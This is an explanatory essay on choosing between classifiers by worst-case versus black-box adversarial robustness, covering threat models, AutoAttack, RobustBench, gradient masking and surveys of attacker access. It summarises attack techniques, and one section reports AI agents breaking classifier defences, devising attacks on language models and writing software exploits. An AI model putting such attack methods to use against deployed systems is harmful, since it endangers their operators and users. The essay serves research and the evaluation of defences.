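# Choosing between classifiers by worst-case or black-box adversarial robustness

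## What does it mean to say that one classifier is more robust than another?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label a photograph of a road sign "stop" or "speed limit", or an e-mail "spam" or "not spam". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose answers depend on weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep labeling inputs correctly when someone deliberately alters them to cause mistakes. According to the taxonomy of attacks by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), researchers showed in 2004 that such alterations could defeat simple spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct them against neural networks.

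Suppose a company is choosing between two image classifiers with about the same clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that each labels correctly. One fails on nearly everything when an attacker has its weights but holds up well against attackers who don't. The other does moderately well against both kinds of attacker. Calling either one "more robust" has no clear meaning until the company has decided what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows, and how to count the failures.

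### What the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the classifier mislabels it. With images, the alteration usually has to be small enough that the correct label stays the same, which requires a way to measure its size.

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, which programs usually divide by 255 to give values between 0 and 1. A norm is a rule that turns a whole list of changes into one number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is ordinary geometric length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make in the stated norm. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every colour value in the image at once, each by at most 8 steps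 on the 0 to 255 scale, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108.

An L2 budget limits the overall length of the change to an image. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, are 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 could use all of it to shift one value by half its range, or to shift all 3,072 by a little over two steps each. The first change is about sixteen times larger than an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows. Moving every value by 8 steps stays within that limit but produces an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. A classifier can resist one sort of change and fail under the other.

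*RobustBench*, a public ranking of image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, sets these two budgets for CIFAR-10 and allows 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on ImageNet-style photographs at 16/255. Anyone who compares a defence's ImageNet score from the first with an attack's score from the second is comparing results for changes that differ fourfold in size.

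A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, knows and can query. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides it into goals, capabilities and knowledge. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, a targeted attacker wants a particular wrong label, and a malware author wants only to have the malware classified as harmless. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, warns that success rates cannot be compared across threat models or objectives, for example between attacks that use hidden triggers and those that use printed patches. Text needs a different notion of capability because words are discrete and, as NIST notes, the altered text has to respect the meaning.

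### Counting the failures

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. For a classifier f, a budget ε and N test inputs:

RA(f, ε) = (1/N) · Σᵢ min { 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ] : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Here xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ its correct label, δ a change to the input and ‖δ‖ the size of that change. The square bracket equals 1 when the classifier's label is correct and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an input counts as 0 if any change within the budget fools the classifier. Making no change is allowed, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is also called worst-case robustness, because it is the accuracy that remains against the best possible attack within the threat model.

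Nobody can evaluate the formula directly for a classifier of useful size. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows up to about 10^3780 versions of that image. Verification programs avoid listing them by reasoning about the network itself. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, the running time of any method therefore grows faster than any polynomial in the network's size in the worst case. Each unit is either on or off, so a naive solver faces up to 2ⁿ cases for n units. The paper's test networks, for aircraft collision avoidance, had 300 units each, or about 10^90 cases. Its solver skipped most of that work and proved several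 properties, so the worst case does not always occur.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, for one common norm, no efficient algorithm can even approximate the size of the smallest fooling change to within a certain factor, again unless P = NP. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) establishes NP-hardness even for ReLU networks only four units wide.

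Verification programs have improved a great deal, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), the report on this year's contest between them, still describes neural network verification as an open problem. The contest included an image network with 138 million parameters, though some of its tasks let only a single pixel change. For vision transformers, a common modern design, the proposers cut the models down to roughly 70,000 parameters and set the perturbation budget at 1/255.

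Evaluators therefore run attacks. An attack a takes each input and returns one altered version within the budget, and the evaluator counts how many labels are still correct:

Acc(f, a) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ f(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ ]

An attack tries at most some thousands of the permitted changes to each input, but an input counts toward robust accuracy only if every permitted change is harmless. Every failure the attack finds is real, but it may miss others, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy: RA(f, ε) ≤ Acc(f, a) for every attack a. Running several attacks and counting an input as safe only if it survives them all tightens the bound. AutoAttack, a widely used standard test, does this with a fixed set of four attacks. The resulting bound can still be far above the robust accuracy. For one classifier, Croce and colleagues measured 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, then 7.4% under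 just one of its four attacks, restarted from 30 random points instead of one.

Verification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, called certified accuracy. It counts only the inputs for which there is a proof that no permitted change fools the classifier. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) lists accuracy under attack as the upper limit on what any verifier could certify. The lower bound is often far too low, and it is weakest for networks that were not trained to be verifiable. These include most adversarially trained networks, which learn from inputs that an attack alters during training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe such networks as strong against known attacks but generally difficult to certify.

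Attacks give only an upper bound on a classifier's worst-case accuracy, so they can rank two classifiers in the wrong order. If the available attacks leave one classifier with 50% accuracy and another with 45%, the true worst-case figures could be 30% and 44%. Only a certificate placing the first classifier above 45% would prove the original order. Without one, the ranking depends on a judgement that the attacks came about equally close to the strongest possible attack on both classifiers.

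Studies of attacks usually report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of attacked inputs whose predicted label changes, but they don't all use the same denominator. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, count only inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, whereas Wang and colleagues divide the number of wrong labels by the number of all altered inputs. On the first definition, a classifier with poor clean accuracy can appear robust because the inputs it already got wrong are left out.

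### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack uses the classifier's weights and gradients. A single gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would make the classifier's answer worse. The attack changes the image slightly in those directions, brings the total change back within the budget, and repeats. Few real attackers have this much information. According to NIST, the main reason to assume it anyway is to test a system against the worst adversary it could meet.

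Even with full access to a classifier, an attacker can fail by using a poor attack. Some defences cause gradient masking, which means they hide the signals that attacks rely on without removing the inputs that fool the classifier. For example, a defence that rounds every colour value can make the gradient zero, which leaves an off-the-shelf attack with nothing to follow. An adaptive attack is designed against one particular defence with full knowledge of it. Against rounding, it might replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use.

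A black-box attack does not use the classifier's weights. In a score-based attack, the attacker submits inputs and sees the classifier's confidence scores. The attacker can estimate the gradient by comparing the scores of slightly different inputs, or can try random changes and keep those that lower the correct label's score. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label. The attacker typically starts from an image that the classifier already mislabels and moves it towards the original while keeping it mislabelled.

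Estimates of how many queries such searches need vary widely. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives a figure of up to tens of thousands for decision-based attacks, while NIST writes that recent black-box techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000.

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack on another model, the surrogate, and tries the resulting images on the target. The attacker can prepare the images without querying the target, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) adopts this strict version. Attackers can also combine transfer with queries, for instance by using a surrogate to find a good starting point for a query search. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, class these as hybrid attacks.

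Suya and colleagues explain that the success of a transfer attack depends on how closely the surrogate's boundaries between labels resemble the target's and on how well the attack generalises beyond the surrogate. A classifier's accuracy under transfer attack therefore depends on the surrogate and the attack method as well as on the classifier itself. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one method fooled its own surrogate 99.9% of the time, a second network of a similar type 57.9% of the time, and a vision transformer 14.5% of the time. A stronger method with the same surrogate and budget fooled that transformer 46.3% of the time.

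A classifier's true worst-case accuracy is a lower bound on its accuracy against any black-box attack with the same budget, because the minimum in the formula already covers every change such an attack could find. Carlini and colleagues point out that the converse does not hold, so robustness to black-box attacks does not guarantee worst-case robustness. The bound also applies to each classifier separately, so it does not determine which of two classifiers is more accurate against black-box attacks.

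### Ten inputs, two classifiers

In this made-up example, classifiers A and B are attacked on the same ten images under the same budget. We assume that the white-box attack is perfect, so its column gives true robust accuracy, and that the transfer attack uses one fixed surrogate. A tick means the classifier labelled the image correctly.

| Input | A, clean | A, white-box | A, transfer | B, clean | B, white-box | B, transfer |
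|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3 | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 4 | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 5 | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 6 | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| 7 | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 8 | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 9 | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 10 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| **Correct** | **9** | **2** | **7** | **8** | **5** | **6** |

A leads B nine to eight on clean accuracy, B leads five to two under white-box attack, and A leads again, seven to six, under transfer attack. This is a ranking reversal, meaning that which classifier leads depends on the measurement. Dong and colleagues saw the order of real classifiers change when they varied only the budget or the number of attack steps. The inequality still holds for both A and B, because neither does worse under the transfer attack than under the white-box attack.

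A leads under transfer only because it started ahead, since each classifier loses two images to that attack. If B had also kept image 7, the two would tie at seven correct, and the attack success rate, as Dong and colleagues count it, would be lower for B (one in eight) than for A (two in nine).

The disagreement is over images 3 to 7. For each of them, a change within the budget fools A. An attacker with A's weights will find it, but an attack using this surrogate does not. An attacker with a better surrogate or enough queries might find it too. If no such attacker appears, A makes fewer mistakes than B on the inputs it receives, attacked or not. This leaves open which column should decide between A and B.

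## Why let the worst case decide?

Researchers who evaluate defences normally go by the white-box column, which favours B. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

- The deployer does not control who attacks the classifier, or how.
- The deployer cannot count on keeping the design secret.
- A classifier that withstands the strongest attack in a threat model withstands every weaker attack in it.
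- So the deployer should compare classifiers by their accuracy under the strongest attack.

Each premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. A classifier's performance against the strongest attack is its guaranteed minimum. The argument also needs a decision rule that favors the classifier with the higher minimum over one that performs better against the attackers it actually faces.

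### The minimax rule

Let 𝒜 be the set of attacks that the threat model allows, including the "attack" that changes nothing. The minimax rule picks the classifier whose lowest accuracy over those attacks is highest:

f* = argmax over f of [ min over a in 𝒜 of Acc(f, a) ]

The name comes from the equivalent instruction to minimise the maximum loss. If 𝒜 contains every possible attack, the inner minimum is the robust accuracy RA(f, ε), because 𝒜 then includes an attack that finds a change that fools f for every input where such a change exists.

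Evaluators have a short list of attacks, so they can only approximate the worst case. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends estimating it image by image, counting an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack tried.

In the example with ten inputs, A's lowest score is two and B's is five, so the rule picks B regardless of how likely each attacker is. Suppose the deployer knew that a share q of all inputs would come from the white-box attacker and that the rest would be unaltered. Out of ten images, A gets one more right than B when they are unaltered and three fewer under white-box attack. A makes fewer mistakes overall when 1 − q > 3q, or q < 1/4. If a mistake on an attacked input is ten times as bad as one on an unaltered input, A is better only when q is below 1/31, or about 3%.

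A deployer who knows q doesn't need the minimax rule. The argument for the rule is that nobody knows q and that q isn't fixed, because attackers choose their methods after finding out what they face. If white-box attacks work well on A and other attacks don't, anyone determined to fool A has a reason to get its weights, so deploying A may raise q. This seems the best reason for the rule, but it applies only where someone stands to gain from fooling the classifier. Carlini and colleagues allow for this in their 2019 guidelines, writing that any loss of clean accuracy may be too much where an attack is very unlikely and an error on an attacked input does little harm.

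### What worst-case testing is for

Security is one of three reasons the same guidelines give for evaluating robustness. People will attack a system if they benefit from its mistakes, as senders of spam and malware do. Carlini and colleagues are less sure about the field's usual example, the altered road sign, since few people have a financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

Another reason is that an adversary who searches for failures can find ones too rare for random testing to catch. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, so the system will almost always look the same as one that never fails. If a powerful adversary can't make a system fail, that is strong evidence that bad luck won't either. But a classifier may have a small change near almost every image that would fool it and still practically never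 meet one by accident. When both candidates fail under white-box attack, as A and B do, their worst-case scores don't show which will fail more often by chance.

The remaining reason is scientific. These tiny changes don't fool people the way they fool classifiers, so robustness measures how far machine vision still is from human vision. That is a reason for researchers to study worst cases, but it does little to help a company choose between two products.

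Carlini and colleagues also write that the purpose should shape the test. A spam detector whose attackers cannot reach the model needs a very different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system. But Carlini and colleagues still want evaluators to assume, in every scenario, an "infinitely thorough" adversary who takes as long as necessary to develop the best attack. The two pieces of advice are consistent if thoroughness refers to effort and not access. An infinitely thorough spammer would try every conceivable way of querying the detector but still wouldn't have its weights. On this reading, the guidelines support taking the worst case within whatever threat model fits the deployment, but this point alone doesn't make the white-box threat model right for everyone.

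### How much secrecy can a deployer count on?

The main argument for assuming white-box access is Kerckhoffs's principle, an 1883 rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to classifiers and conclude that nobody can reasonably assume a defence will stay secret, even in a black-box threat model.

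The principle permits a secret key, but a classifier's weights make a poor one. According to Carlini and colleagues, a legitimate secret must be easy for the defender to replace if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about it. Replacing the weights means training the network again, and every answer the classifier gives depends on them and so reveals a little about them.

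Although weights make a poor key, attackers don't necessarily have them. Athalye and colleagues, who are as strict as anyone about evaluation, say a compelling threat model should grant the attacker at least knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to query the classifier. They list the weights among the things a defender might withhold. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore justifies assuming an attacker who knows how the company made its classifier and can send it inputs. Whether to assume that the attacker also has the weights depends on facts about leaks, theft and published models.

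An attacker who knows the training recipe can train a copy of the classifier and use it as a surrogate, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) warn in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that this attack is often weak. Two networks with the same architecture can differ a great deal internally if training started from different random weights. They say even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

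### The strongest attack anyone has tried

A classifier that withstands the strongest possible attack also withstands weaker ones, but evaluators can only measure accuracy under the strongest attack they have run. In past evaluations, this accuracy has sometimes been far higher than the worst-case accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, that had been presented as robust against white-box attackers without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking caused by the defence's design. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

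One of the six was thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the colour value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training, designed their own attack for the encoded inputs, and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as usual but calculated the gradient as if each hard step were a smooth ramp, a technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% in their tests. Anyone who had gone by the published scores would have chosen the less robust classifier while believing they were following the minimax rule.

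The inventors' own results had already shown that their white-box attack was too weak. They also tried a transfer attack, using images made on an ordinary adversarially trained network, and it cut accuracy to 67%, lower than their white-box attack did. No black-box attack can beat the best possible white-box attack, so a stronger white-box attack had to exist. Athalye and colleagues list such a result among five signs of gradient masking. The other four are that random sampling finds fooling changes that the gradient attack misses, a single large step works better than many small ones, a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, and an attack with no limit on its budget still sometimes fails.

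Researchers then began to treat the list as a test that a defence passed if it showed none of the five signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a defence can mask its gradients without showing any of them. Athalye and colleagues had already cautioned that the signs might not cover every case.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, researchers tested almost no new defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then took thirteen defences from three leading conferences and defeated all of them with existing techniques, although almost all had already been through some adaptive test. Often the inventors had tested their defence with an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier one, without changing the attack to suit their own.

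The most dramatic case was k-Winners-Take-All, a network that keeps only the largest few outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs survive, so the gradient at any one point is almost useless for predicting what happens a short distance away. The inventors reported 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each image, took 100 steps in the averaged directions, and reduced accuracy to 0.16%. The design had therefore undone nearly all the benefit of the adversarial training.

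All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues chose failed, but this is not an estimate of how often defences fail, because they picked defences that each illustrated a different idea. That tends to favour unusual designs over the many small variations on adversarial training. Both of the 2018 defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

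Measured accuracy under attack can overestimate worst-case accuracy but never underestimate it, and the overestimate is largest for designs that existing attacks don't suit. A deployer who follows the minimax rule and picks the classifier with the highest measured minimum accuracy from a long list is therefore selecting partly for real robustness and partly for defences that nobody has yet attacked properly.

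### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack to stop this by giving every classifier the same demanding test. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* combines four attacks that need no tuning, since poor tuning was one of the most common reasons attacks failed. Each attack runs only on the images that the classifier still gets right after the previous attacks.

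It begins with Auto-PGD, a gradient attack that sets its own step size. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the classifier's error, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. This lets it explore the permitted changes widely at first and then refine the most promising ones with smaller steps.

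AutoAttack then repeats the search with another measure of error. The usual one, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. When that probability is extremely close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero. A designer can bring this about by accident, simply by multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant, which changes no label and removes no fooling input. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio:

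DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max{ z_i : i ≠ y } ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't change the ratio, so rescaling no longer hides a classifier's weaknesses. AutoAttack uses a version that targets nine wrong labels in turn, which covers every wrong label in CIFAR-10.

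The last white-box attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Square Attack, which is score-based, then makes up to 5,000 queries per image. It uses no gradients, so it can fool some classifiers that seem robust only because they mask their gradients.

Croce and Hein tried the set of attacks on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 classifiers the drop was more than ten points. They recommend it as a minimal test for new defences and do not regard it as the ultimate attack.

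RobustBench ranks classifiers by their accuracy under attack, and Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack as its standard test. If anyone finds an attack that lowers a classifier's accuracy further, the maintainers list that result too and rank the classifier by the lower accuracy.

Croce and colleagues leave three sorts of defence out of their ranking. Classifiers with zero gradients, such as those that round their inputs, need either black-box attacks, which are usually weaker, or approximations that somebody has to design case by case. Randomised classifiers can give the same image different labels on different runs, so the definition of robust accuracy has to change. For classifiers that run an optimisation while classifying, gradients take a lot of computation. Croce and others re-tested nine defences of this third sort in 2022. Croce and colleagues accept that the exclusions may bias the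 ranking, but they prefer that to listing scores they can't trust. A missing defence could therefore be good or bad, and a deployer would need a custom adaptive attack to find out.

As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench is a large network adversarially trained with 300 million synthetic images. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. A normally trained network on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. No plausible error in the attacks could reverse their order in robust accuracy.

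Smaller differences can reverse under a different attack. The second-place entry is the leading network plus MeanSparse, an operator that smooths out small variations in the network's internal signals. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than the leader, but only 73.10% under an attack with Auto-PGD and BPDA. RobustBench has three similar cases, in which an addition to an existing network appeared to help until someone ran an attack suited to that addition.

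| Data set and addition | Network alone | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse on the top entry | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse on the fourth entry | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, neural ODE block on the eleventh entry | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-100, MeanSparse on the top entry | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

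In every row, the addition appears to improve the network by one to five points, but the better attack leaves it slightly behind the network without the addition. These rankings reverse between two white-box evaluations with the same data set, norm and budget. For the neural ODE block, which passes the network's signals through a differential equation, the better attack was a transfer attack from the network without the block. The comparisons call for some caution because people attack a surprising new entry harder than a familiar one. But the networks without additions have ordinary gradients, which AutoAttack handles best.

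The ImageNet ranking probably has the same weakness. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the top entry at 4/255 is a vision transformer with MeanSparse, which has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% under AutoAttack. Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack alone, and so also puts MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%, a figure that a better attack has since lowered. The ranking is also incomplete. Bunzel notes that its newest classifier dates from 2024, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a transformer that reaches about 71% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. That transformer is not the top entry in Bunzel's data.

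### When expert attacks become cheap

Language-model agents can read a paper, write code, run it and try again, which has weakened the assumption that breaking an unusual classifier takes a specialist. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. If that were still true, a deployer could reasonably expect few specialists to take an interest in attacking their classifier.

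*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents can do the specialist's job. The agent receives a defence's description and code, and has to produce altered images that fool the defence. According to an earlier version of the paper (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the researchers searched more than 600,000 papers, found 211 distinct defences with public code, and got 46 of them to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 exercises from a self-study course whose instructors had rewritten known defences to be easy to analyse.

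The best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real implementations, or about 19 of 51. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real code. The newer Claude Opus 4 broke only slightly more of the exercises (79%) but more than twice as much of the real code (30%). In the earlier version, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real code.

Published attacks had already broken some of these defences, so the models might have remembered those attacks. Memory seems to explain little of their success, since giving an agent the attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate. A successful attack also doesn't prove a defence worthless, because some of the implementations were simplified or badly tuned.

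Those models are now several generations old, and 2026 results on related tasks suggest that agents have become considerably better at this kind of work. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented white-box attacks on language models, and these attacks outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods tested. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. With a two-hour limit per task and standard protections switched off, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Success rates were substantially lower with the protections on, but not zero. Neither study involved image classifiers, so they don't update the 37% figure, but it is probably out of date.

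Easy access to expertise affects the minimax argument in two ways. It helps with measurement, because a company can have agents attack its own candidate classifiers before choosing between them. A defence that looks strong only because nobody has attacked it properly is then more likely to fail in testing than in use. Easy access also undermines one common reason for ignoring worst-case scores, which is that hardly anyone has the skill to carry out a worst-case attack.

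Agents don't give attackers access to the model. In AutoAdvExBench, the agents started with the defence's complete code. Even with a very capable agent, an attacker who can only send queries is still a black-box attacker. Someone arguing that white-box attackers are rare can no longer rely much on the difficulty of the attacks. They now have to argue that few attackers can get the weights, or that few would gain anything by using them.

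## What access do real attackers have?

People who work on deployed systems make both arguments. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on classifiers that detect intrusions in network traffic, states that a real attacker has no white-box access to these classifiers and that nobody designs such systems for outsiders to query. On this view, the practical attacks are blind changes that require neither the classifier's weights nor its outputs. If the same is true of other deployments, the white-box column in the ten-input example records attacks that will not happen, and the company should choose A.

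### Is a white-box attacker always an insider?

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, object that researchers demand white-box tests without justifying them. They focus mainly on classifiers protected by a detector, a second program that flags suspicious inputs. A fully white-box attacker knows the classifier, the detector and even the detector's alarm threshold, while the defender knows nothing about the attacker. Miller and colleagues think it possible that no defence could pass such a test, even in theory, without raising too many false alarms.

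They argue that in security-sensitive settings, an attacker could only know this much with help from a well-placed insider. Companies have other ways to deal with insiders, such as limiting what each employee knows and monitoring suspicious behaviour, and it isn't reasonable to expect a detector to protect against them. A company could also choose at random among several defences for each input, so that even an insider couldn't predict which one it would use. The attacker could respond by submitting several altered images, but that would take more work.

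Miller and colleagues also report that, on CIFAR-10, attack success peaked at about 13% when the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector, and at about 25% when the attacker knew both. They counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the classifier and got past the detector.

This argument offers little support for A, because both figures assume that the attacker knows the classifier. Miller and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because the best type of classifier for a task is often common knowledge, an attacker with labelled data can train a surrogate, and one without good data can query the target to learn how it behaves. They see no comparable way to learn about a detector that doesn't reveal its decisions. They therefore recommend a threat model that is white-box for the classifier and black-box for the detector. For a company comparing two classifiers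 without detectors, this is the same as the white-box test.

### The attacks that people have found

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make a stronger case for A, based on what attackers have done. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or involved gradients.

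They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing pages, websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples and passed them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found tricks that have been known for decades.

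The sample contains pages the detector was unsure about, so it would miss pages that made the detector confidently wrong, as a strong gradient attack can. The detector would have passed those pages as harmless, and no expert would have looked at them.

Their second case is Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers. The first layers block attacks that need many attempts, such as query-based ones, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The final decision combines several layers and is delayed, so a spammer may get no useful feedback. An attacker who had the weights of one network would still have to get past the rest of the system.

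The third example is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Neither team needed the model's weights, which fits the claim that real attackers rarely look for them. The contest also shows that a few hundred queries can be enough for someone who knows the field.

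Evtimov, Cui and colleagues reached similar conclusions in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020). They had full access to deployed Microsoft systems with millions of users, and judged unsophisticated attacks more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against. Even attackers who knew every software component and all the model's parameters seldom succeeded at the first attempt. They had to try inputs and see what happened, so a system that stops answering after several suspicious inputs can hinder an attacker who already has the weights.

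None of this rules out gradient attacks that nobody noticed. Suppose the victim of each successful attack has a 1% chance of noticing it, working out how the attacker made it and publishing the case. After 100 such attacks, there would still be a 37% chance that no victim had published a case.

The true chance may well be low. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect and respond to attacks on their machine-learning systems. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)", and they call for forensics research that could settle it.

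The simple attacks they found are better evidence than the absence of complicated ones. An attacker who can get past a detector with old tricks has little reason to try anything more elaborate until the old tricks stop working.

### How many deployers give outsiders access?

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. About half had models in production, and more than three quarters worked for companies based in Europe or North America. Each answered questions about access to one of their projects.

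In the 271 projects Grosse and colleagues studied, the weights were inaccessible in 75.5% and public in 7.7%. A white-box attacker also needs to submit inputs, and only 4.1% of the projects (about 11) gave outsiders both kinds of access. Without the requirement for weights, the share rose to 34.6% (about 94 projects), so by these figures black-box attackers have roughly eight times as many possible targets as white-box attackers.

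Many of the black-box attacks studied by researchers are unrealistic too. About 16% of respondents allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries over the model's lifetime, and a similar share set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of the eleven published attacks in the comparison needed. Another 7.4% of projects accepted inputs from outsiders but kept the weights and outputs private, which leaves an attacker with little except transfer attacks.

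The 4.1% measures only the access that deployers knowingly give. It leaves out theft, accidental leaks, reverse engineering and dishonest employees, and Grosse and colleagues warn that real exposure may be higher. They also asked how likely respondents were to notice an attack, but couldn't use the answers because they clustered so evenly around the middle of the scale. An earlier survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), found reports of evasion, in which attackers fool a trained classifier with altered inputs.

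The survey's figures also don't account for what an attacker could gain. A malware detector installed on millions of computers counts the same as a small internal tool. A company choosing between A and B doesn't need the average, because it knows whether it plans to publish its weights or let strangers send queries.

Keeping weights private may protect a company less if it built its model from a public one. In the survey, almost half of the respondents (48.1%) took a model from someone else and fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further on their own data. If the original is public, an attacker who identifies it can fine-tune another copy and use that as a surrogate. This copy should match the target more closely than a surrogate trained from different random weights, because it starts from the same weights as the target, but the match still won't be exact.

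In one test by Miller and colleagues, an attacker trained a surrogate by querying the target, a classifier for the 100 categories of CIFAR-100. The attack made the target give a wrong label more than 80% of the time, but the specific wrong label the attacker wanted only 56% of the time. When the attacker knows less about the target, success can be 33% or lower, according to a study that Raff, Benaroch and Farris cite in the paper discussed below. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a study of transfer attacks on a deployed file classifier, acknowledges that real attackers might not need gradients.

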